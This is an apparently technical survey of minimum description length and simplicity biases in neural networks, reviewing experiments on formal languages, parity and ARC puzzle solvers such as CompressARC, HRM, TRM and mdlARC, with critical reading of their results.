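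The order of the data also affects how much structure a network extracts. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers on chess games in two formats. When the moves came first, the model could work out the final board by following them. When the final board came first, the model had to infer how the game might have reached that position. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except with small computing budgets, where there was no difference. The two formats would have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity.

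Finzi and colleagues suggest choosing training data with high epiplexity, because the network may reuse the circuits it builds on other tasks. Their proposal fits the view of reasoning as a set of reusable procedures better than a simple preference for the smallest model does. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task, since the structure may be irrelevant to that task.

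### Weakness as an alternative to length

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, accepts that learners need a bias but argues that they should favor weak hypotheses rather than short ones. A hypothesis is weak if it rules out little, and Bennett measures weakness by counting the statements compatible with it. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong. Bennett advises that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

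Choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits is close to the maximum entropy principle. If a hypothesis allows M possibilities and we treat them as equally likely, their entropy is log₂ M, so the weakest hypothesis that fits also has the highest entropy.

Bennett compared the two biases on binary addition and multiplication. Each string had four input bits and four output bits, so each operation had 16 correct strings. From some of these strings, a program found both the weakest and the shortest logical formula that fitted them. It then used each formula to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. The table shows how often each formula recovered exactly the 16 correct strings.

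| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as an advantage of 1.1 to 5 times. The factor of 5 comes from comparing 5% with 1%, where both formulas nearly always failed, and the small difference for addition with six strings is well within the margin of error. The two- to threefold advantage with 10 or 14 strings is more convincing.

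However, the experiment doesn't really test MDL. Bennett measures a formula's length by counting its clauses, so a clause that stands for a complicated condition adds no more length than a simple one. In Bennett's main counterexample, the shortest hypothesis has one clause and the weakest has two. If the length of each clause depended on what it means, the weakest hypothesis might be the shorter one. The experiment also involved no neural networks, and Bennett only speculates that training a network for weakness might bring about grokking.

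The proof that weakness is the best choice has a problem too. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, where a task consists of some situations and the correct decisions in them. The proof counts a separate task for every subset of the decisions that a hypothesis allows, which makes weak hypotheses appear to solve more tasks. But by Bennett's own definition, a hypothesis solves a task only if it allows exactly the correct decisions in those situations. So for any set of situations, each hypothesis solves exactly one task, however weak it is. By this count, all the hypotheses that fit the training examples do equally well, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. Weakness may still be a useful bias for arithmetic, but the reason would be specific to arithmetic.

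### The lowest-degree function that fits

Networks may also prefer functions of low degree, which, like low frequency, is a kind of simplicity that can conflict with program length. To see what degree means, write each bit as 1 if it is 0 and as −1 if it is 1. Any function of the bits is then a polynomial. For three bits, rule B ("an odd number of bits are 1") becomes

x₁x₂x₃

which equals −1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. Its degree is 3, because it multiplies three variables together.

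Now suppose that the third bit is always 0 in training, so that x₃ = 1. The simpler polynomial x₁x₂ then fits the training data just as well. A learner that prefers low degrees will choose it and be wrong on every input whose third bit is 1. Abbe and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, that if some bits never change during training, the lowest-degree solution treats them as constants. According to Lotfi Jandaghi's thesis, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2025), several kinds of network trained by gradient descent, including Transformers, tend to learn solutions of this type.

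The same bias can prevent length generalisation. Suppose a network learns parity on strings of five bits, padded with zeros to a length of ten. The lowest-degree solution multiplies the first five variables and ignores the padding. On random ten-bit strings, it is right only when the last five bits contain an even number of 1s, which happens half the time, the same rate as guessing. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree solution always ignores the extra positions, so it fails whenever the true rule uses them.

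A learner biased toward short programs would probably do better here. "Multiply all the bits" is shorter than "multiply the first five bits" in most programming languages, and both fit the training data. Conversely, a sum of 100 bits with an arbitrary plus or minus sign for each has degree 1 but takes about 100 bits to describe.

Lotfi Jandaghi tested ways to work around the bias. Networks learned parity from fewer examples and in less time when they trained first on strings with few 1s. Another method is a scratchpad, in which the network writes out intermediate steps. With an "inductive" scratchpad, where each step depends only on the one before, networks solved arithmetic problems up to six times as long as those in training. Parity shows why this can help, because we can compute it by multiplying a running result by one new variable at a time, and each step has a degree of only 2, however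 long the string is.

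## Training networks to minimise description length on algorithmic tasks

Ordinary training leaves the length of the network's description out of the loss. Some researchers have added this term and trained networks to minimise the two-part code. For this to work, the objective has to score the right solution better than the alternatives, and the search has to be able to find it. Experiments so far have had more success with the objective than with the search.

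### Encoding a recurrent network in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. Some connections carry a unit's value forward to the next step, which gives the network a memory. The researchers encode a network as the number of units, followed by each unit's activation function, bias and outgoing connections, with a destination and a weight for each connection. A linear unit adds no extra bits, a ReLU or sigmoid unit adds 4, and a unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1 adds 8.

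Every weight is a fraction, encoded as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, so the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits including its sign.

| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.25 |
| 0.501 | 501/1000 | 41 | 0.251 |
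| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.023 | 23/1000 | 33 | 0.0005 |

This code gives a weight of 0.023 a longer description than a weight of 0.1, although a squared penalty would be much smaller for 0.023. The code therefore penalises a network for storing information in the decimal places of a small weight. But moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.501 adds 32 bits, and moving it on to 0.6 removes 28. The description length changes so irregularly that it has no useful slope, so gradient descent can't minimise it.

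### Searching by evolution

Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 125,000 random networks without hidden units, divided into 250 groups. The algorithm repeatedly picks two networks from a group and copies the one with the shorter total description length, making a random change to the copy. The copy then replaces the other network. A change might add or remove a unit or connection, or alter the top or bottom of a fraction. This continues for 25,000 generations, with a few networks moving between groups.

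Most of the tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, and the network has to predict the next symbol. It must count to do this for every n. Dyck-1 consists of balanced brackets. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so the network must also remember the order in which they opened. In the last task, the network adds two binary numbers, reading their digits from right to left.

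The table compares the evolved networks with the best of 84 kinds of recurrent network trained by gradient descent. The training sets had 500 strings for most languages, 20,000 for Dyck-2 and 400 pairs of numbers for addition. Each score is the percentage of predictable symbols or digits that the network got right. For the bracket languages, it is the percentage of steps at which the network gave every impossible symbol a probability below 0.005.

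| Task | Evolved under MDL | Best trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 99.8 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100 | 99.8 |
| aⁿb²ⁿ | 100 | 99.9 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100 | 98.9 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 10.8 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.3 | 89.0 |
| Binary addition | 100 | 79.4 |

A network could score 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ without ever predicting the end of a string, because the test strings had about 520 of each letter on average.

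The evolved networks are small enough to check by hand, and Lan and colleagues proved that the six with perfect scores are correct on inputs of any length, though two of them give only approximate probabilities when more than one symbol is possible. The aⁿbⁿ network has one hidden unit, which goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b. The "end of string" output is always about 0.0000003, so it is the largest output only when the count reaches zero and the other outputs vanish.

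The addition network keeps a carry. At each step it adds the two digits and the old carry. It halves this sum and rounds down to get the new carry, then subtracts twice the new carry from the sum to get the digit of the answer. This procedure works for numbers of any size and is reasoning in the sense used here, though the network learned it through MDL training on 400 examples with numbers only up to 20.

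### Was it the objective or the search that failed?

The evolved networks failed on two languages, Dyck-2 and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. For Dyck-2, Lan and colleagues built a correct network by hand and found that its total description length was 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the evolved network. The correct network scored better on the objective, so the failure came from the search. They also attribute the failure on aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ to the search, which is plausible because similar counters evolved in the other tasks, but they report no such comparison for that language.

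The objective also didn't always give the best score to the most accurate network. The reported network for each task was the one that did best on the test data out of three runs. Choosing the one with the shortest description instead would have lowered accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ from 100% to 97.6%.

Evolution could also change the architecture and use kinds of unit that the other networks lacked, so the comparison with gradient descent is uneven. A better test of the objective keeps the evolutionary search and changes only what it minimises. Lan and colleagues did this for aⁿbⁿ, where the lowest possible loss on the test set is 0.258 bits per symbol. L1 penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2, the penalty used in weight decay, penalises their squares.

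| What the search minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Test cost, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network description only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Data cost only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Data cost and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Data cost and L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Data cost and network description (MDL) | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The code length is infinite when a network gives zero probability to the symbol that comes next. This result covers only one language, but it is good evidence that the objective itself makes a difference.

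### Starting from a perfect network

Another way to set aside the problem of search is to start with a correct solution and see whether training keeps it. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a perfect aⁿbⁿ network by hand. They used an LSTM, a common recurrent network in which gates control what enters and leaves the memory. They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The one that did best on validation data had been given no n above 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

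The perfect network scores badly on the usual objectives. Its loss on the training data was 0.358, slightly higher than one trained network's 0.357. With an L2 penalty, the values were 37,200 for the perfect network and 42 for the best trained one. The perfect network's value is so high because it was built by hand with weights of 127 and more, which hold its gates fully open or shut. Weights of around 20 would probably be enough at a computer's usual precision, but the penalty would still be about 20 times that of the trained network. Exact counting seems to need large weights, which weight decay discourages.

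Under MDL the order was reversed, with 3,920 for the perfect network and 5,880 for the trained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because gradient descent almost never produces weights that are short fractions. This encoding therefore gives nearly every trained network a long description, even if rounder weights would work just as well. Lan, Chemla and Katzir also changed the perfect network's weights in random directions and found that its MDL score got worse. Almost any network whose weights are short fractions would pass that test, whether or not it could count.

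Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared the penalties on six languages. Four came from the earlier work. The other two were "Arithmetic", which contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and "Toy English", which contains sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each language had a perfect network. Three of these networks came from the 2022 work, one came from an evolutionary run under MDL, and the researchers built the other two by hand.

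In the first experiment, a genetic algorithm started with one copy of the perfect network among random ones and could change both weights and architecture. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the lowest possible loss.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
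| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Even the "no penalty" runs had a limit on size, at three times the description length of the perfect network.

A network can have a small gap and still make serious mistakes, because the test weights each string by its probability. In aⁿbⁿ, strings with n above 22 make up only 0.04% of the total weight. The L1 network for this language had a gap of 0.2%, yet it gave zero probability to at least one correct symbol. This happened in 16 of the 18 runs that didn't use MDL and one of the six that did. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with a tiny number to avoid an infinite loss.

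In the second experiment, the architecture was fixed and the genetic algorithm could change only weights and biases. All the penalties did well on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with gaps of 0.2% or less. On Dyck-2, the gap was 0.0% for MDL, 2.8% for L1 and 11.2% for L2. On Toy English, it was 0.8% for MDL, 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2.

Abudy and colleagues' conclusion that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations holds for the counting languages but, by their own figures, not for Dyck-2. The imperfect network from the first experiment takes 327 bits to describe and encodes the training data in 2,130 bits, for a total of 2,457. A perfect network from the second experiment takes 490 bits to describe and encodes the data in 2,122, for a total of 2,612. The imperfect network therefore has the better MDL score. Its description is 163 bits shorter and its encoding of the data is only about 9 bits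 longer, and at that rate the perfect network would need about 19 times as much data to catch up. This is the same trade-off as between a shortcut and a rule. A shorter perfect network may exist, but the search didn't find one.

### What gradient descent did to the perfect networks

The third experiment used Adam on the three languages whose perfect networks have smooth activation functions. MDL has no gradient, so the experiment had to leave it out. Each entry is again the percentage above the lowest possible test loss.

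| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every objective made the networks worse, and the penalties did more harm than the plain loss. But Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, and the right strength depends on the task. The runs were also short. With L2, the sum of squared weights in the aⁿbⁿ network fell only from 719 to 708, so the experiment shows which way training pushes a perfect network, but not where the network would end up.

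The weights' description length rose much more sharply. For aⁿbⁿ it rose from 274 bits to over 5,500, because gradient descent moved simple weights to values with long decimals. Most of those extra digits probably don't affect the predictions. Hinton and van Camp's variational code wouldn't use bits to encode them, and its length changes smoothly with the weights, unlike that of the fraction code.

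### Parity with a smooth objective

Shaw and colleagues tested their variational code on parity. They trained small Transformers on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The networks had 42 layers, enough to handle one bit per layer. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that goes through the string and flips its answer at every 1, then compiled it into weights.

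| Starting weights | Objective | Model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right, and guessing would score about 50% on the longer strings. The objective ranks the correct solution first, since its description is over 3,000 times shorter than the trained network's. Gradient descent failed to find that solution, and the network it did find scores very poorly on the objective. Its description is 28 times longer than a plain list of the training labels, which takes only 100,000 bits.

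Changing the optimiser didn't help. With plain SGD, it took 2.4 million bits to describe the model and another 158,000 to describe the data, and the network scored 49.6% on longer strings.

To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four bits from input to output. The hand-set solution took 99 bits in total, while the best one trained from a random start took 337. Both used a prior made of three Gaussians whose positions and widths could change during training. In the hand-set solution, the prior had separate narrow peaks at the few values the weights take, but when training began from a random start, the peaks merged into one broad hump.

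Encoding weights with a single-humped distribution makes the description longer in two ways. First, suppose the sign of a weight has to store one bit. With narrow peaks at −1 and 1, this takes exactly 1 bit. With one Gaussian centred on zero, the weight has to be far enough from zero for its sign to be reliable, which takes about 1.7 bits for 99.9% reliability. The second effect, which is probably larger, comes from weights at zero. A simple procedure leaves most of a network's weights there, and with a narrow peak at zero each one takes almost no bits. Under a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a weight that must be within about 0.01 of zero takes about 6 bits, so 200,000 such weights would take 1.2 million bits.

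This explanation is still a suspicion, because Shaw and colleagues saw the collapse in the copying network but did not show that preventing it would solve parity. The initial weights may matter too. The Transformer failed to fit the data unless it started with very precise weights, which have long descriptions from the outset. Even a better prior might not be enough, since a penalty on description length does not indicate which small changes lead from a memorised table to a loop that flips a bit.

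### What ordinary learners find simple

Description length can also measure the bias of networks trained in the usual way. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained small networks on so few examples that several rules fitted equally well. In one test, the only training example mapped 40 copies of "a" to 40 copies of "b". A network might learn to count the input's length and produce that many copies of "b", or to produce 40 copies for any input.

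The preference was measured by extending the training data with new answers that followed one of the rules and calculating the prequential code length of the extension, then repeating this for the other rule. The rule with the shorter code is the one the network continues more easily. Training itself did not penalise description length.

They compared LSTMs, convolutional networks (which combine neighbouring symbols) and Transformers, with 100 runs of each. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed a rule perfectly on new inputs. The LSTM here has attention, which lets it look back at particular input symbols.

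| Training data | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a's → 40 b's | 99% count | over 90% memorise | over 97% memorise |
| 20 a's → 40 b's | 98% double | 100% memorise | 100% memorise |
| Four nested strings such as aaaabaaaa → b | 30% take the middle symbol | 100% take the fifth symbol | 69% take the middle symbol |
| "Thrice" before 36 of 40 symbols | 0% for either rule | 75% apply it to the other four | 82% ignore it for the other four |

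Code length showed preferences that these percentages did not. In the last test, no LSTM followed either rule perfectly, but the code was shorter for applying "thrice" (62 nats) than for ignoring it (71 nats).

Kharitonov and Chaabouni say the results are consistent with Solomonoff's theory, because networks tend to follow the rule with the shorter description. But this is close to true by definition, since a short prequential code means that the network predicts the rule's answers early. The useful finding is that the rule with the shortest code differs between the three architectures. If all three had a strong bias towards short programs, it should mostly be the same rule.

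The LSTM's behaviour is also hard to explain by program length. It never learned to count after an example with 10 symbols, but nearly always did after one with 40. A program that memorises the output has to store the output's length, but storing the number 40 takes only about two more bits than storing 10. These tendencies were fairly stable when the researchers changed network size and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training), reversing in only 3 of 136 settings. Still, the networks had one layer and no pretraining, so the Transformer's tendency to memorise is weak evidence about large language models.

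### Attempts to close the gap

Evolutionary search can minimise a non-smooth objective, but it needs far more computation than gradient descent. Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours in each evolutionary run to adjust a very small network, while their gradient descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. They suggest either building hardware and software for such searches or finding a smooth substitute for description length.

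The theory published in 2026 addresses the objective more than the search. In their work on recursive language models, Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for short rules, but they assume that the search has already succeeded. Musat's *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* gives some support to using the squared penalty as a substitute for description length. It doesn't contradict the experiments on formal languages, because those networks were tiny and their weights didn't have the fixed precision that Musat's theorem requires. But rounding the weights to fixed steps brings back the original difficulty, because the loss is then constant between steps and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

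A smooth objective may be easier to minimise when the architecture already contains much of the structure the solution needs. CompressARC, a system that solves ARC puzzles by compressing them, takes this approach.

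## Solving ARC puzzles by compression

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured cells, each pair made up of an input and its correct output. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, a green line has to grow until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess is correct only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are right.

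François Chollet published the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. The rules rely on ideas most people already have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC is therefore a fairly direct test of reasoning from a few examples. The average person solves about 76% of the 400 public training puzzles, which are easier than the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles used in competitions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

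### The shortest program that prints the puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treat ARC as the task of finding the shortest program that prints every puzzle, where the program can print anything in place of the missing answers. If a program already produces three pairs of grids by one rule, it would need extra code to treat the fourth pair differently. The shortest program should therefore fill in the missing answer by following the same rule.

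Nobody can search through all programs, so their system, CompressARC, considers only programs of one form. For each puzzle, such a program does the following:

1. It uses a stored number, called a seed, to draw an array of random values, z, from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It feeds z into a neural network with stored weights. The network outputs a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
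3. It uses a second seed to draw colours from these probabilities. With the right seed, all the known grids come out exactly as they should.

The length of the program depends on the lengths of the two seeds. Suppose the network needs z to have certain values, and one random draw in a thousand is close enough. If we try the seeds in order, we can expect to find a good one at around number 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to write down. More generally, imitating a draw from a different Gaussian, with means μ and variances Σ, takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two. The second seed takes about as many bits as the usual loss on the known grids, which is also called the cross-entropy. The total is

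KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids

where N(0, I) is the original Gaussian. Finding a 100-bit seed would take about 10³⁰ tries, so CompressARC never looks for the seeds. It only calculates how long they would be, which gives a smooth loss that gradient descent can reduce by adjusting μ, Σ and the weights. This is the variational code with one big change. The code now describes the network's random input, and the weights are free.

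The network has about 76,000 weights and treats all colours alike except black, which is usually the background. It also treats all orderings of the examples alike, and all rotations and flips of the grids. It therefore cannot favour red over blue or up over down without information from z, and that information takes bits. For instance, matching four colours to four directions means choosing one of 24 arrangements, which takes at least 4.6 bits.

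Treating the examples alike also makes the answer follow the rule. The loss doesn't include the missing grid, so it doesn't directly train the network to get that grid right. But the network applies the same weights to the test pair as to the other pairs, so what it learns from them carries over unless it uses z to treat the test pair differently.

### One puzzle through training

In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide the input into nine boxes. In the output, the corner boxes stay black and the middle one turns magenta. The top box turns red, the bottom one blue, the right one green and the left one yellow. The table shows how CompressARC's answer developed.

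| Training steps | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 50 | Light blue lines in the right places, with no pattern in the other cells |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells have similar colours |
| 200 | Larger patches of colour end at the lines, and the corners are black |
| 350 | The side boxes have the right colours but untidy edges, and the middle has a tinge of magenta |
| 1,500 | Correct, apart from occasional slips |

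Because z is random, the answers vary between training steps. CompressARC collects them and submits roughly the two most common.

The network stores z as 18 arrays, each indexed by a different combination of example, colour, direction, row and column. By the end of training, only four held any information. Liao and Gu explain in a blog post that two gave the positions of the light blue lines in each example, one matched colours to directions, and one marked magenta and light blue as having special roles. A person might summarise the puzzle in much the same way. However, z doesn't contain the instruction to colour the boxes, so that must be in the weights.

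Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some repeats, one of the four arrays lost all its information, and CompressARC then usually failed. The KL penalty can therefore remove information the solution needs, much as Hinton and van Camp's penalty did when they applied it at full strength from the start.

### What earned the score

With 2,000 training steps per puzzle, or about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, CompressARC solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the evaluation puzzles. It solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), which runs competitions based on the puzzles. More training would probably not have helped much, since the evaluation score was already 19.25% after 1,000 steps. These are impressive results for a network that was not trained on any other puzzle, but it is hard to tell how much MDL contributed to them.

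One problem is that CompressARC doesn't count the bits needed to describe its weights. A grid takes at most about 3,000 bits to list, so a puzzle with five known grids takes at most about 15,000. CompressARC trains a new set of 76,000 weights for every puzzle, and even at one bit each, they would take five times as many bits as the list. A better code might shorten them a lot, but Liao and Gu didn't use one and call the omission "somewhat reckless". They say that counting the weights would amount to penalizing their squares, and that they don't know whether it would matter.

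The free weights seem to let the network memorise. In a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, the information in one array of z fell sharply between steps 600 and 1,000, although the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu believe that the network had moved the positions of some cells out of z and into its weights, where storing them adds nothing to the loss.

Liao and Gu give mistakes in the known grids more weight than the information in z, because this worked well in practice. This is another way the loss differs from the program length that training should minimise in theory.

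The architecture may also explain part of the score. Liao and Gu designed it by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. They argue that the program has to state the architecture only once but needs new seeds for every puzzle, so a complicated architecture is worthwhile if it shortens the seeds. This argument is reasonable for hundreds of puzzles, but it also means that people did part of the compression before training began.

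One layer of CompressARC shifts a grid by one cell, and another carries values across the grid in a straight line. Liao and Gu believe that individual layers like these give CompressARC its abilities, which include cropping, filling in gaps and connecting dots. It can't count, rotate shapes, extend a pattern over a long distance or repeat an operation many times. Many multi-step procedures require repetition, so this last limit seriously restricts its reasoning.

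Liao and Gu report no experiments that remove the KL penalty, the symmetries or the special layers one at a time. They did train a U-Net, a standard image network that lacks all three features, on each puzzle alone. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles, and it solved no puzzle whose input and output grids had different shapes. Training it on randomly transformed copies of the examples, which is another way to teach symmetries, lowered its score on the training puzzles from 2.5% to 1%. So CompressARC's features work well together, but the comparison can't show how much the compression objective contributes.

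Earlier solvers also relied on hand-designed parts. Sébastien Ferré applied MDL to ARC in *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), using explicit models of a grid's contents. The best competition entry at that time solved 20% of the competition's puzzles by brute-force search through chains of handmade transformations. Liao and Gu list a later rule search that reached 40% on a private set without training. A search for short descriptions also depends on its designer, who chooses how the descriptions are encoded.

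### Learning from many puzzles at once

MDL favours compressing puzzles together if they share routines, because each shared routine then counts only once. Liao and Gu expected joint compression to improve CompressARC but didn't try it because it would have slowed their experiments. Other small systems train on many puzzles together. They learn from the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, which any solver may see, but never from the answers to the test inputs.

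| System | Training puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One at a time | 20% | about 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% | – |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 960 puzzles | 41% | 2% |
| mdlARC | Many together | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Many together | 45% | 8% |

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights and passes each puzzle repeatedly through two small networks. Its designers credited this structure for its performance, but ARC Prize reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that an ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. Removing the 560 puzzles that weren't part of the evaluation from the training data lowered the score only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM works much like CompressARC, by using gradient descent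 to store a program for each puzzle in the weights. It guessed that training HRM on one puzzle at a time would give about the same score as CompressARC, but did not have time to check.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer and a working memory. It updates the memory six times, then uses it to update the answer, and repeats this many times with the same weights. TRM solved 87.4% of very hard sudoku puzzles. The score fell to 82.4% with two separate networks and to 79.5% with four layers and fewer repetitions.

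These results are weaker support for MDL than they appear to be. Reusing a few weights gives a network a short description, but TRM's advertised size of 7 million weights excludes the table of vectors it uses to identify the puzzles. The blog post *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* puts the total at over 300 million.

HRM and TRM need these vectors because, when they answer, they receive only the new input and a label for the puzzle, not the example pairs. Training therefore has to store information about the rule in the label's vector. The vector has a similar role to z in CompressARC, but no KL penalty limits what it holds. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the score of a published copy of TRM fell from 40% to zero when they replaced the correct labels with others. This drop follows from the design, since the network needs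 the right label to apply the right rule, so it doesn't prove memorisation.

In their other tests, this copy of TRM scored 38.25% after the first recursion step, and further steps raised this only to 40.5%. Both scores come from a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. Without the vote, the full network scored 29.25%, so voting mattered much more than the further recursion steps.

### A test of joint compression

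The most direct test of joint compression is mdlARC, a small Transformer whose developer began with an argument from MDL. *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)* points out that a program for turning inputs into outputs doesn't compress the input grids, which also contain regular patterns. The post predicted that every solver would improve if it compressed the inputs as well as the outputs, and if it compressed all the puzzles together. The first version of mdlARC, which had 28 million weights, did both and solved 27.5% of the evaluation puzzles for about two dollars of computing.

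The latest version, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The developer measured the effect of several changes.

| Version of mdlARC | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Latest version | 44% |
| Also learns to predict the input grids | about 40% |
| Trains on each puzzle separately | 20% |
| No three-dimensional positions | 24% |
| No shared vector for each puzzle | 24% |

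Training on all the puzzles together more than doubled the score, as predicted. The prediction about the inputs was apparently wrong, because the latest version no longer learns to predict the input grids and does at least as well. Under MDL, any saving in the total length counts, but a shorter description of the inputs doesn't necessarily help to predict an output. The developer still expects compressing the inputs to help in some situations.

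The 20% for separate training equals CompressARC's score and fits ARC Prize's guess about HRM. This version of mdlARC had no KL penalty and no layers designed for particular kinds of puzzle. If it still trained on recoloured, rotated and flipped copies, as the full version does, it could have learned most of the symmetries built into CompressARC. That would suggest the KL penalty contributes less to CompressARC's score than the symmetries do. Running CompressARC without the penalty would be a better test.

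The table also shows that performance depends heavily on how the network receives the grids. The three-dimensional positions place the output grid directly above the input grid, so that matching cells line up. This clearly builds human knowledge into the solver, which the developer objects to, and removing it lowers the score by 20 percentage points. Li (2025), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, similarly found that a standard image Transformer fails on most ARC tasks, even with a million examples of each, and emphasizes two-dimensional positions and objects. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, reached 54.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by giving an 18-million-weight network the grids as images and training it only on ARC data.

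*arc tiny transformer models* reports that another plain Transformer, with 50 million weights, solved 47.75% of the evaluation puzzles after further training on their example pairs. When three copies voted, the score rose to 51.5%. The last two systems both beat CompressARC without a special compression objective, though they were trained on far more data.

### Where the leading models stand

Large pretrained models now solve nearly all of ARC. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results* for the leading models in November 2026.

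| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models scored below 1% on it in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, using fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels in one run. The score depends on what the model can remember, and Astra reached at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

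These scores show that AI can solve the puzzles, but they are weak evidence about inductive bias because the models were trained on enormous amounts of data. ARC Prize warned in 2025 that this data probably included many ARC puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's standard colour code even though the instructions did not mention ARC or colours.

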